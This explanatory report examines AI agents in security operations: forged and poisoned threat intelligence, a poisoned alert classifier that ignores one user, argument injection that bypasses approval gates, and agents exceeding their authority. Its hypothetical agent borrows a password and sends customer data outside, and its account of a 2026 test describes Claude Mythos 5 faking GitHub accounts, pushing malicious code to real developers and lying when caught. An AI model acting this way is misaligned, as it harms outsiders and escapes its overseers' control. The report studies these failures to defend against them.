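People have struggled to recognise forged intelligence since well before current models. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write false threat descriptions. Professional threat hunters were as likely to judge the false descriptions true as the genuine ones. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), human annotators also could not tell generated intelligence from genuine, whether or not they had a background in computer science.

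These studies show that writing style no longer reveals a forgery, but an analyst at work may still detect one by looking up the publisher or checking a claim against the company's logs.

Software that filters intelligence also makes mistakes. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a post is about security. They had ChatGPT-4o rewrite 11,074 security posts from Twitter so that they sounded much the same but no longer described a threat. In one example, "RCE", which normally stands for remote code execution, became "Remote Configuration Expansion". Three analysts then removed 1,340 posts that did not look security-related.

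A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the remaining fakes as security-related, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 68% for GPT-5-mini. The specialised classifier's result looks worse partly because the researchers had refined their prompt until most of the fakes got past that classifier.

These figures measure how often a filter lets through irrelevant text, which could bury genuine warnings and waste analysts' time. They do not measure how often a model believes a false claim about a real domain.

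Confirmed cases of attackers poisoning an intelligence platform are rarely public, but false reports do spread. Shafee and colleagues describe criminals on web forums who announce major data breaches that turn out to be invented or copied from old leaks. News outlets and intelligence feeds sometimes repeat the claims before anyone has checked them.

### Errors on genuine reports

Agents also misread accurate reports. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 real reports on attack campaigns. The reports averaged 3,009 words, while earlier studies had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs.

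The models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities the attackers had exploited, but 28% to 33% of the vulnerabilities the models named were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues think this is because long reports also mention other groups and earlier campaigns, which the models confuse with the main subject. Training the models further on similar reports often made them worse. GPT-4o correctly identified 72% of campaigns before this training and 58% after.

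The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. For vulnerabilities, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points, so a company could not safely tell the agent to act whenever its confidence exceeded 90%.

Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they repeated the extraction task ten times, the range they calculated for each score was at most two percentage points wide. Stable averages can still hide changes in individual answers, which matter to an analyst who asks about the same report twice.

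All three models date from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better. But Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found similar errors in newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. In one case, a Microsoft bulletin listed many vulnerabilities and a separate report described attacks on one of them. GPT-5 treated them all as exploited in the same campaign. An agent that made this mistake could send staff to fix the wrong systems first.

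Genuine reports can also contradict each other. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, some advisories claimed that installing the patches fully solved the problem, while others warned that the attackers might have left a way back in. The first group led one model to wrongly treat patching as enough.

Conflicting reports were the most common problem for general-purpose models, affecting 25.4% of cases. Meng and colleagues reduced this to 4.2% by filtering the evidence and telling the models to explain disagreements. The same approach was less effective for unfamiliar patterns from emerging threats, where errors fell from 22.3% to 7.9%. Forged reports about emerging threats also have the fewest genuine reports to compete with.

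*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark based on the daily work of a large company's threat researchers, likewise found that models struggle to tell correct information from incorrect. Its workflow therefore adds trusted databases and human experts.

### Ranking documents by authority

A model that cannot tell whether a claim is true may still be able to judge how reliable the claim's source is. GPT-5 was fairly good at this in tests by Meng and colleagues, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a forger can imitate a reliable source, so another approach is to look at how each document relates to the others.

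*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports rarely link to each other, so a language model compares pairs of documents and estimates how far the newer one continues the older one. The result is a link from the newer document to the older one, with a strength between 0 and 1.

The PageRank score of document *i* is:

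score(*i*) = (1 − *β*)/*n* + *β* × Σ [*w*(*j*, *i*)/*W*(*j*)] × score(*j*)

Here *n* is the number of documents and *β* is 0.85. The sum covers every document *j* that links to *i*, *w*(*j*, *i*) is the strength of that link, and *W*(*j*) is the total strength of all links from *j*. Every document starts with the same small score and gains more when other documents build on it, especially if those documents have high scores.

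To avoid favouring old documents, AuthRank then multiplies a document's score by 1 − *λ*(*t* − *r*) once its age *t* exceeds a chosen period *r*. Jia and colleagues measure age in months and set *λ* to 0.01, so a document loses 1% of its original score for each month beyond *r*. To help new reports from established authors, AuthRank also adds the average score of the author's earlier documents. Finally, it rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

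Suppose the wholesale company's store contains four documents. A security firm published the first report 26 months ago. A recent news article builds on that report. The same firm's new report builds on both, with a link strength of 0.6 to the old report and 0.2 to the article. The fourth document is the forged blog post, which has no links. If *r* is six months and authors with no earlier documents get no bonus, the scores are:

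| Document | PageRank | After time decay | Author bonus | Total | AuthRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's old report | 0.1001 | 0.0800 | 0 | 0.0800 | 0.53 |
| News article | 0.0455 | 0.0455 | 0 | 0.0455 | 0.10 |
| Firm's new report | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0800 | 0.1175 | 1.00 |
| Forged blog post | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.00 |

For example, the article's PageRank is its starting score of 0.15/4 = 0.0375, plus 0.85 × (0.2/0.8) × 0.0375 from the firm's new report.

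When the agent asks a question, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, choosing them by similarity. It then keeps the half with the highest AuthRank. If the agent needs two passages here, the system retrieves all four and keeps the firm's two reports, even if the forged post matches the question best. Jia and colleagues considered combining similarity and authority into one score, but found that documents with high authority could then displace more relevant ones.

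The example also shows a serious weakness. The firm's new report and the forged post have the same PageRank because nobody has built on either yet, so only the author bonus separates them. If an unknown researcher had written the report, it would have received the same AuthRank as the forgery.

### How well AuthRank works

Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on a forged blog post much like the one that could mislead the wholesale company's agent. The post described a domain as a harmless source of browser extension updates, when an attacker planned to use it for malware. It also cited a clean VirusTotal result, which a malicious domain may well have if nobody has reported it yet.

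Without AuthRank, the forged post ranked first, with a similarity of 0.84 and an authority score of 0.05. The model answered that the domain was benign. With AuthRank, a genuine document ranked first, with a similarity of 0.68 and an authority score of 0.21. The model answered that it did not know, because none of the relevant documents had much authority.

"Unknown" is the right answer here because there was no reliable information about the domain, but it only helps if the agent keeps investigating. An agent that treats "unknown" as "no evidence of a threat" and closes the alert would make the same mistake as before.

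The researchers also asked five questions about known attack groups, with ten forged passages for each. The model answered four correctly. For example, it identified Cozy Bear as Russian although the forgeries called it Chinese. For the other question, the system retrieved only forged passages, and the model declined to answer because they all had low authority. These groups are famous, so the model may have known the answers from training. The results therefore provide little evidence about new threats.

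The whole collection contained only about 300 excerpts, and Jia and colleagues describe these cases as illustrative. They ran a larger test on MS MARCO, a standard set of general questions, with one to five forged documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases, without using dates or author names, which the dataset lacks.

The tests covered only attackers who did not know about AuthRank. An attacker who did could publish more forged posts that link to the first. In the four-document example, two such posts with no other links would raise the first post's PageRank to 0.0675, just above the old report's 0.0667. Real collections are much larger, but forged posts are easy to write. The attacker could also put a respected author's name on them.

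Jia and colleagues acknowledge that AuthRank penalises genuine first reports by unfamiliar authors, but they did not measure how often it suppresses them. This gap is important because the first warning about a new attack may be the most valuable document in the collection. AuthRank seems better suited to deciding how much checking a document needs than whether the agent sees it.

### Poison that stays after the incident

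If the company copies the forged post into a shared store, every agent that uses the store may retrieve it, even after the original web page has disappeared. In the 2021 forgery study, researchers added their fake text to a cybersecurity knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about threats. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, the graph then returned invented attackers and misleading lists of indicators.

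An attacker who can edit a stored document may need to change only a few words. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) replaced words in descriptions of attacks until the descriptions fooled a stand-in classifier. A description of port scanning needed five replacements, the fewest of any sample.

False intelligence can also persist in the agent's memory. Suppose the agent relies on the forged post and saves a note that the domain belongs to a browser extension. A month later, another alert includes the domain and the agent retrieves its note. The claim now looks like the company's own finding, and nothing connects it to the blog post. Deleting the post from the store would not remove the note. Each saved conclusion should therefore list its source documents, so that staff can find and withdraw everything that came from a forgery.

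False intelligence is harder to remove once it is in a model's training data. Shafee and colleagues added 9,402 of their fakes, wrongly labelled as security-related, to the specialised classifier's training data over seven rounds. Its F1 score, which combines how many real posts it finds with how often its positive answers are right, fell from 0.93 to 0.57. It stayed above 0.90 until they had added 4,500 fakes. An attacker would need to get thousands of posts past the company's analysts to do this much damage.

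A narrow attack might need few poisoned training examples. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to classify alerts. They used 1,100 invented alerts, including 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice that they had labelled benign. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in a separate test.

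Karlsen and Eilertsen argue that a company might adopt such a model because it seems to perform well. The poisoned models were 82.7% accurate overall, compared with 17.3% for Qwen and 18.0% for Llama before fine-tuning. But 85% of the alerts in the clean dataset were benign, so a model that labeled every alert benign would score about as well. The 82.7% and 17.3% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the poisoned models labeled every alert benign and the original Qwen model labeled every alert malicious.

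The poisoned models may therefore have stopped detecting attacks altogether instead of learning to ignore only Alice's malicious alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report results for other users' malicious alerts, which would settle the question. The models fine-tuned on clean data also did badly, with Llama missing 20% of Alice's malicious alerts and Qwen missing 71%. A company that adopts a fine-tuned model should test how many real attacks it catches for different users and systems, since overall accuracy can hide a complete failure.

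### Which safeguards help?

Corroboration works only if the second source is independent, and ten posts that repeat one forged report are still one source. Meng and colleagues recommend removing near-identical reports and requiring several publishers before the agent expresses high confidence. Park and colleagues found that retrieving several documents made agents much less likely to accept a forgery when correct documents existed, but did not help when there were none.

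Instructions that told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not worked better. In five exercises, they cut the share of forgeries accepted from 100% to about 0%. The agents in these exercises could fall back on source code, and the forger did not adapt to the instructions, so the defence may work less well elsewhere.

The company's own telemetry is often the best second source. If a post claims that the domain serves a browser extension, the agent can check whether the laptop has that extension. It can also see that a word processor launched the script that contacted the domain, which a browser extension would not explain. A forger who has never seen the company's network will struggle to write a story that fits these details.

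Expiry dates help because indicators become outdated. An attacker may abandon an internet address within days, and its next user may be an innocent business. The time decay in AuthRank is far too slow for such addresses, since a document takes 100 months to lose all its authority after the initial period. Companies should give addresses much shorter lifetimes than file hashes, which always identify the same file. A verdict that a domain is harmless should also expire quickly, because its owner can start using it for an attack at any time.

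A list of services that the agent may never block limits the damage from false indicators. For the wholesale company, it would include the payment provider, the login service, software updates and online backups. People should maintain the list, because an agent that can edit it can be manipulated into removing an entry. The list should not suppress alerts, though. Attackers often store malware on popular cloud services, so a service that is too important to block can still be part of an attack.

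The most private way to look up indicators is to download whole feeds and search them locally, so that nobody outside learns what the agent asked. If the local copy lacks the newest indicators, as it may, the agent can send its question through an intermediary, such as a commercial intelligence provider that fetches the page from its own network, so that the intruder sees the provider's address instead of the company's.

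An intermediary does not hide the victim if the malware's web address contains a subdomain or code unique to the wholesale company, because the intruder will recognise it no matter who makes the request. The agent should first look up hashes and domain names in existing records, and leave live visits and file uploads to an analyst who has decided that the answer is worth the risk of alerting the intruder.

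## When does an agent go beyond what it was authorised to do?

An agent goes beyond its authority when it takes a step that the organisation has not approved, even if every system involved allows it. This can happen without an attacker deceiving the agent. In tests from 2026, models drafting response plans often included actions that needed an approval nobody had given, and one model attacked a real software project unrelated to its task.

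### Four kinds of escalation

Unsupervised escalation means an agent extends its own reach without a person's agreement. (In a SOC, "escalating" a case also means passing it to someone more senior, which is almost the opposite.) There are four kinds of unsupervised escalation, and a single action can involve several.

| Escalation | What the wholesale company authorised | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
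| From investigating to changing systems | Reading the file server's login records | Stops file sharing on the server |
| To higher privileges | Using its own credentials | Uses another account's password that it found in a file |
| To further hosts (computers on the network) | Examining the laptop and the file server | Logs in to the backup server |
| To outside parties | Looking up the intruder's domain in published reports | Sends logs to the company that hosts the domain |

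Suppose the wholesale company has told its agent to investigate the alert on the laptop and find out whether the intruder reached the file server. The agent may isolate the laptop, but the operations manager decides everything else. The night might then go like this:

1. The agent needs to know whether the login at three in the morning was a backup. The backup server's schedule would settle the question, so the agent tries to log in there.
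2. Its credentials don't work on the backup server. A configuration file on the file server contains the password of the account that the backup software uses, so the agent uses that instead.
3. The schedule shows no backup at three. It does show a new job, created twenty minutes later, that will delete every stored backup at six.
4. It is now ten to six. The agent cancels the job and disables the backup account, since the intruder probably used it.
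5. Network records show that invoices went to a rented server abroad. The agent emails the hosting company to ask for a shutdown and attaches a log extract with customers' names in it.

The company had asked its agent to examine two machines. By six o'clock the agent had borrowed a password, changed a third machine, stopped all future backups and sent customer data to a stranger. Each step followed sensibly from the one before, and cancelling the job was probably right. But if asked, the operations manager would probably have approved the cancellation within a minute, and might have pointed out what disabling the account would do.

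Agents can drift like this because almost any step might help an investigation, and the limits they received at the start may soon be far back in their context.

Shared service accounts make it easier for an agent to drift beyond what it was authorised to do. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and companies often let several programs share one so that they have fewer to maintain. The account then collects every permission that any of those programs needs. When the agent uses the backup account, the backup server checks only whether that account may log in. It cannot check whether the backup software is the program using the account, or whether anyone approved the agent's use of it.

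Sharing an account also makes it harder to tell the agent's activity from the intruder's afterwards, because the backup server's log would show both under the same account name. Giving the agent its own account helps, but an agent with administrator rights on the file server can still read other programs' passwords there.

### When the agent should have called someone

An agent can also respect every limit and still fail by not alerting a person. If it correctly stops when its credentials don't work on the backup server, but then records the login as "probably a backup" and closes the alert, the backups disappear at six while everyone is asleep.

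The agent may also recognise the attack but keep investigating while ransomware spreads, because nobody told it when to stop and alert a person. Delay can also have legal consequences. Under the EU's data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach, and its lawyers can't start work on a breach that the agent has detected but not reported.

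Stricter limits make this failure more likely, unless the company also tells the agent whom to alert when it reaches one.

### How often models propose unapproved actions

Models do not reliably follow an approval rule placed in their instructions. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses et al., 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote two response plans per incident, 800 in total. The models could only propose actions, not carry them out.

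Each plan listed actions from a catalogue of five: collecting forensic data, isolating a computer, resetting administrator credentials, blocking an outside address, and restoring a computer. The catalogue marked isolating and restoring as needing approval. For one of the two plans, the instructions also included the written policy, with a reason for each rule. A plan violated the policy if it included isolating or restoring a computer with no approval in the incident record.

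| Model | Written policy | Plans with a violation | Unapproved restorations | Unapproved isolations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 89 | 9 |

The policy helped GPT-5.2 slightly but made Claude much worse. Barbieri and colleagues did not investigate why. Almost all of Claude's extra violations were restorations, and one rule in the policy required responders to collect forensic data before restoring a computer. Claude may have read this rule as describing a normal response that ends with restoration. A flat ban may be easier to follow than a rule that depends on someone's approval, since telling models not to execute any fixes worked for most of them in Shah's LogJack tests.

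The models did get the order right. Whenever they proposed restoring a computer, they had already put evidence collection earlier in the plan.

Barbieri and colleagues then passed every plan through a verifier, an ordinary program that applies the policy's rules in a fixed order. It adds missing mandatory actions, inserts missing prerequisites, and deletes unapproved actions. For example, if a plan consisted only of restoring a computer, the verifier would insert evidence collection and then delete the restoration, recording both changes. The same plan and rules always produce the same result, which is not true of a second language model acting as a judge.

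The verifier deleted 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations), which reduced violations to about zero. The plans also came closer to what the SOC's analysts had done. In Claude's plans with the written policy, the share of actions that the analysts had also taken rose from 67% to 93%. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times, they found between 422 and 435 unapproved restorations each time.

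If the verifier deletes a proposed restoration, the analyst may never learn that the model recommended it. The verifier can instead hold the action for a person to decide, but analysts then have more proposals to read.

### Did the analysts really break no rules?

By the same measure, the analysts who handled the 200 incidents committed no violations. This comparison is much weaker than it looks because the researchers had no approval logs. They reconstructed the analysts' actions by mapping the tasks recorded in the SOAR system to the five actions in the catalogue, and inferred approval from the same mapping.

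In the published counts, an isolation apparently counted as unapproved only if the analysts had not done it themselves. The analysts isolated a computer in 191 incidents. The models proposed the same in 721 of their 764 plans for those incidents, and none of these proposals counted as a violation. All 35 isolations that counted as violations came from the other nine incidents.

None of the analysts' recorded tasks mapped to restoring a computer, so the analysts could not violate the rule on restorations, but every restoration a model proposed violated it. The analysts may have been more cautious than the models, or a different team may restore computers and its work does not appear in the SOC's records.

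The analysts' perfect score was therefore almost guaranteed. The paper's finding that the verifier never deleted an action the analysts had taken was almost guaranteed too, because the verifier deleted only actions they had not taken. The violation rates mostly measure how often a model proposed restoring a computer when the analysts' records showed no restoration. They do not show that the model would have restored it without permission, because a list of actions has no place for a condition such as "if the manager agrees".

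Only the two approval rules affected the results. The policy also required containment for one type of attack, and evidence collection before restoration, but no plan broke either rule. All the incidents came from one institution, and the researchers chose them partly for variety, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

The models also did too little in one respect. Of the 764 plans for incidents in which the analysts had reset administrator credentials, 515 left out that step. No rule required it, so the verifier did not add it.

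### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The clearest case of an agent acting against outsiders comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated company networks in 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as breaking in and finding protected data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

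In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then concluded that the target network downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for the source. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, coincidental matches in keywords and network records led it to two developers unconnected with the test.

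The agent created fake GitHub accounts and submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix. One account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent called it an "honest mistake" and tried to add a new malicious version while pretending to fix the problem. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. AISI staff learned of the attack only because general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

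In another run, an agent published its GitHub password so that agents in other runs could use the account, and some did. XenoSpectrum also reports that in six runs Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's statement that no agent attacked its systems, unless the institute did not count the machine it had set aside for the agent.

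UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders. Some instructions also mistakenly put the network that the agent needed off limits, which left no permitted way to succeed. Mythos 5 tried to use that network anyway in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum. But UK AISI found that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

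Mythos 5 had described the developers it targeted as invented "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest misunderstanding. They restarted the run from just before the malicious submission, using simulated tools. When a long task fills a model's context, software replaces the older material with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

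With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every trial, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured conclusions that let it continue. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

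The researchers also placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
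| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret, because its output in 89% of runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

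Mythos 5 was also the outlier in Anthropic's own replays, beginning the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic suggests that better training may explain why newer models behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure, because the newer Claude models also recognised alignment tests much more often and may behave well only when they suspect one.

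### What carries over to defensive work

The percentages above are weak evidence of how often a responder agent would act against outsiders. UK AISI's agents had an attacker's task, while a responder agent does not need to break into anything to do its job. A company can also restrict its agent's internet access, and UK AISI no longer grants it by default. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about situations other than cybersecurity challenges.

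The missing filters are a smaller difference than they seem, because Anthropic already offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work without the classifiers built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews. However, UK AISI said the exact configurations it tested are not commercially available.

The model's behaviour when it got stuck probably does carry over. Investigations often reach a dead end, such as a server that the agent can't log in to, and the useful response is to report the problem. Anthropic thinks the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. An agent that prioritises finishing the task could also misjudge who owns a system, such as by assuming that a server belongs to the company it is working for because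 the server's name looks familiar.

Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers, and five other models showed the same gap in the replays. A company therefore can't establish that an agent will respect its limits by asking it. Long investigations also need summaries, and a summary that omits a limit on the agent's authority may remove that limit from the context.

Instructions about scope can also be wrong. Anthropic reviewed four other incidents in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Security teams also run drills, and an agent that has worked through many of them might mistake a real system for part of another drill.

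### The law on striking back

If the intruder's script contains the address and password of the server that received the stolen invoices, the agent could log in and delete the invoices. This would probably be illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, even though it might look like containment.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage a computer by sending it commands. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet. It has an exception for lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but none for victims. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017, and again in 2019, would have given victims a defence for some actions outside their own networks, but it did not pass either time.

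The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids access that a person knows is unauthorised. It also forbids unauthorised acts that impair a computer, if the person intended the impairment or was reckless about it. Finding the password to a server is not the same as having permission from whoever controls it, even if the server holds stolen files.

These rules matter partly because the server may not belong to the attacker. Intruders often store stolen data on computers they have broken into, so the agent might be deleting files from, for example, a dental practice that does not know it is a victim. It could also destroy evidence that the police need. If the server is in another country, that country's law may apply as well.

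Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an agent acts unprompted. If no employee knew that the agent would log in, prosecutors might struggle to prove intent. Recklessness could be easier to prove if the company gave the agent unrestricted internet access and knew that agents sometimes attack outsiders. Courts have had little opportunity to decide such cases.

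The wholesale company can still act on its own systems, for example by blocking the server's address, isolating the laptop and resetting passwords. Beyond its own network, it can report the server to the police or ask the hosting company to shut it down. Microsoft has repeatedly obtained court orders to seize domains that criminals were using. Reports and complaints disclose information, so someone at the company should first decide which records to share and remove the customers' names.

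## Which technical limits still work after the model has been fooled?

Limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model can still stop a fooled agent from running the intruder's program, reaching further machines or erasing the record of what it did. They can't stop it from taking a permitted action against the wrong target or from reporting that nothing is wrong.

Defences that rely on the model, such as the labelled fields that Pandey and Bhujang tested, make it less likely to be fooled but do little once it has been. In the table, the wholesale company's agent has already accepted a false instruction from a log.

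| Limit | What it still prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Deleting logs or stopping services | The agent gives a false report or reads secrets |
| Separate credentials for each task | Logging in to machines outside the task | The agent misuses the machines inside it |
| Network restrictions | Downloading the intruder's script or sending invoices to an unknown server | Data leaves through a permitted service |
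| Isolated working copy | Damage to live systems and original evidence | The agent draws a false conclusion from the copy |
| Snapshots | Permanent loss of the data they contain | Effects outside the snapshot remain |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Hiding what the agent did | The action itself goes ahead |

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what the tool may act on, how much data it returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. The wholesale company could hide the containment tools from the agent during the investigation, restrict its log searches to the laptop and the file server, and give it login times without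 invoice contents.

Agents are poor judges of how much access they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) instead assigns this decision to the software that runs the agent and issues its credentials. That software needs a trustworthy description of the task. If it bases permissions on a plan the agent wrote after reading the intruder's text, the intruder can influence the permissions. The machine names in the original alert are a safer basis for permissions.

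*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends credentials that are unique to each run, narrow in scope and quick to expire. For example, the company could issue a credential that only allows reading login records on two machines for one hour. An intruder who stole it could not use it on the backup server, or anywhere after the hour ended. Because each run would have its own credential, investigators could also tell which run performed each action.

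Agencies from five countries give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They also recommend checking permissions at every request, because an access decision made when the agent started may be out of date. If an analyst withdraws the agent's access to the file server, the agent's next command on that server should fail.

Narrow permissions can slow down an investigation. For example, the agent may need the backup schedule to explain a 3 a.m. login, but its credential won't work on the backup server. The company could let the agent get read access to the schedule automatically, but require a person to make any changes to the server.

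### Network restrictions and working copies

A shell with no internet connection can't download the intruder's script or send invoices abroad. The agent can still look up threat intelligence through an intermediary, but its search queries can contain stolen data. Data can also leave through permitted services, as it did when Nakajima's agent used a forensic tool's connection to an AI service.

The company can also have the agent examine a copy of the laptop's disk inside a sandbox, an environment with its own files and little or no access to other systems. If the agent runs the malicious script there, it damages only the copy, which staff can discard. But the copy includes the intruder's planted text, so the agent can still reach a false verdict. The copy also becomes outdated while the intruder keeps working on the live network, where containment has to happen.

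Sandboxes can also fail. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models escaped their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

### Why a list of permitted programs is not enough

Many agents are allowed to run seemingly harmless programs without approval, such as tools that search files or show a software project's history. But some of their options can write files or start other programs. In an attack called argument injection, someone who controls these options can use a permitted search to run arbitrary code.

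In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that it had used argument injection to run code through three popular agents without triggering their approval gates. One agent blocked the best-known dangerous options, but the testers found two other permitted programs whose options were unrestricted. They used one to write a file and the other to run it. Neither step needed the shell's special characters, so filtering those characters would not have stopped the attack.

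Blocking every dangerous option is difficult because common programs have hundreds of options, and new versions can add more. Blocking all options would make the programs nearly useless. Trail of Bits considers lists of permitted programs fundamentally flawed without a sandbox and recommends sandboxing as the main defence.

Its second choice is a separate handler for each task, which accepts a few values and builds the command itself. The handler must mark where the options end, or a program may interpret a search term as another option. One of the three agents had handlers that left out this marker, and the testers exploited that.

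### A short list of actions in place of a shell

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, apply the handler approach to incident response. Their agent has no shell for containment. It reads an incident and proposes actions from a closed list:

- block an internet address
- kill a process
- quarantine a file
- delete a file
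- disable a user
- run a script from a prepared template

The model chooses the action and supplies its target, such as an address or a process number. A central program called the manager then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format. The manager inserts the target into a command template for Windows, Linux or macOS. Before the command runs, software checks that it uses a permitted program and contains no destructive patterns or special shell characters.

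The manager also limits how many actions can run in each cycle and how soon an action can run again on the same target. It saves every command with the model's reasons and the result.

This design prevents the model from writing commands, so planted text can't add new ones. The instruction in the intruder's maintenance note to download and run a script would fail at the first check because the list has no such action. But the list includes deleting a file, which could destroy evidence. A company that wants to preserve evidence should remove that action, since quarantining a file also stops it from running.

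The short list also makes the agent less useful. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that it favours containment over more complicated repairs, such as installing patches or reversing configuration changes. Those repairs would need a longer list or a person's approval.

### One proposed action, check by check

Suppose the intruder wants to stop the wholesale company's backups before starting the ransomware. Instead of a maintenance note, the intruder plants a false claim that attackers are using the backup software's account. The agent treats the claim as true and proposes to disable the account.

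| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the action on the list? | Yes, the agent may disable a user |
| Does the target have the right format? | Yes, it is a valid account name |
| Can the manager build the command from a template? | Yes |
| Does the command use a permitted program and avoid dangerous characters? | Yes |
| Has the agent acted on this target recently? | No, so the command may proceed |
| Does the agent's credential cover the action? | Yes, because the company lets it disable compromised accounts |
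| Does a company rule forbid the action? | No, nobody wrote a rule about service accounts |

The command runs, and the backups stop. Every check worked as designed, but none tested whether the backup account was involved in the attack.

A list of protected accounts would have stopped this command, as would a rule in a program like SOCpilot's verifier. Such lists can protect systems the company knows it can't do without, but they can't show whether an ordinary employee's laptop is healthy. For that, the manager needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's report. Before disabling an account, it could search the login records itself and require a suspicious login by that account. An intruder who had actually used the backup account could still satisfy this requirement.

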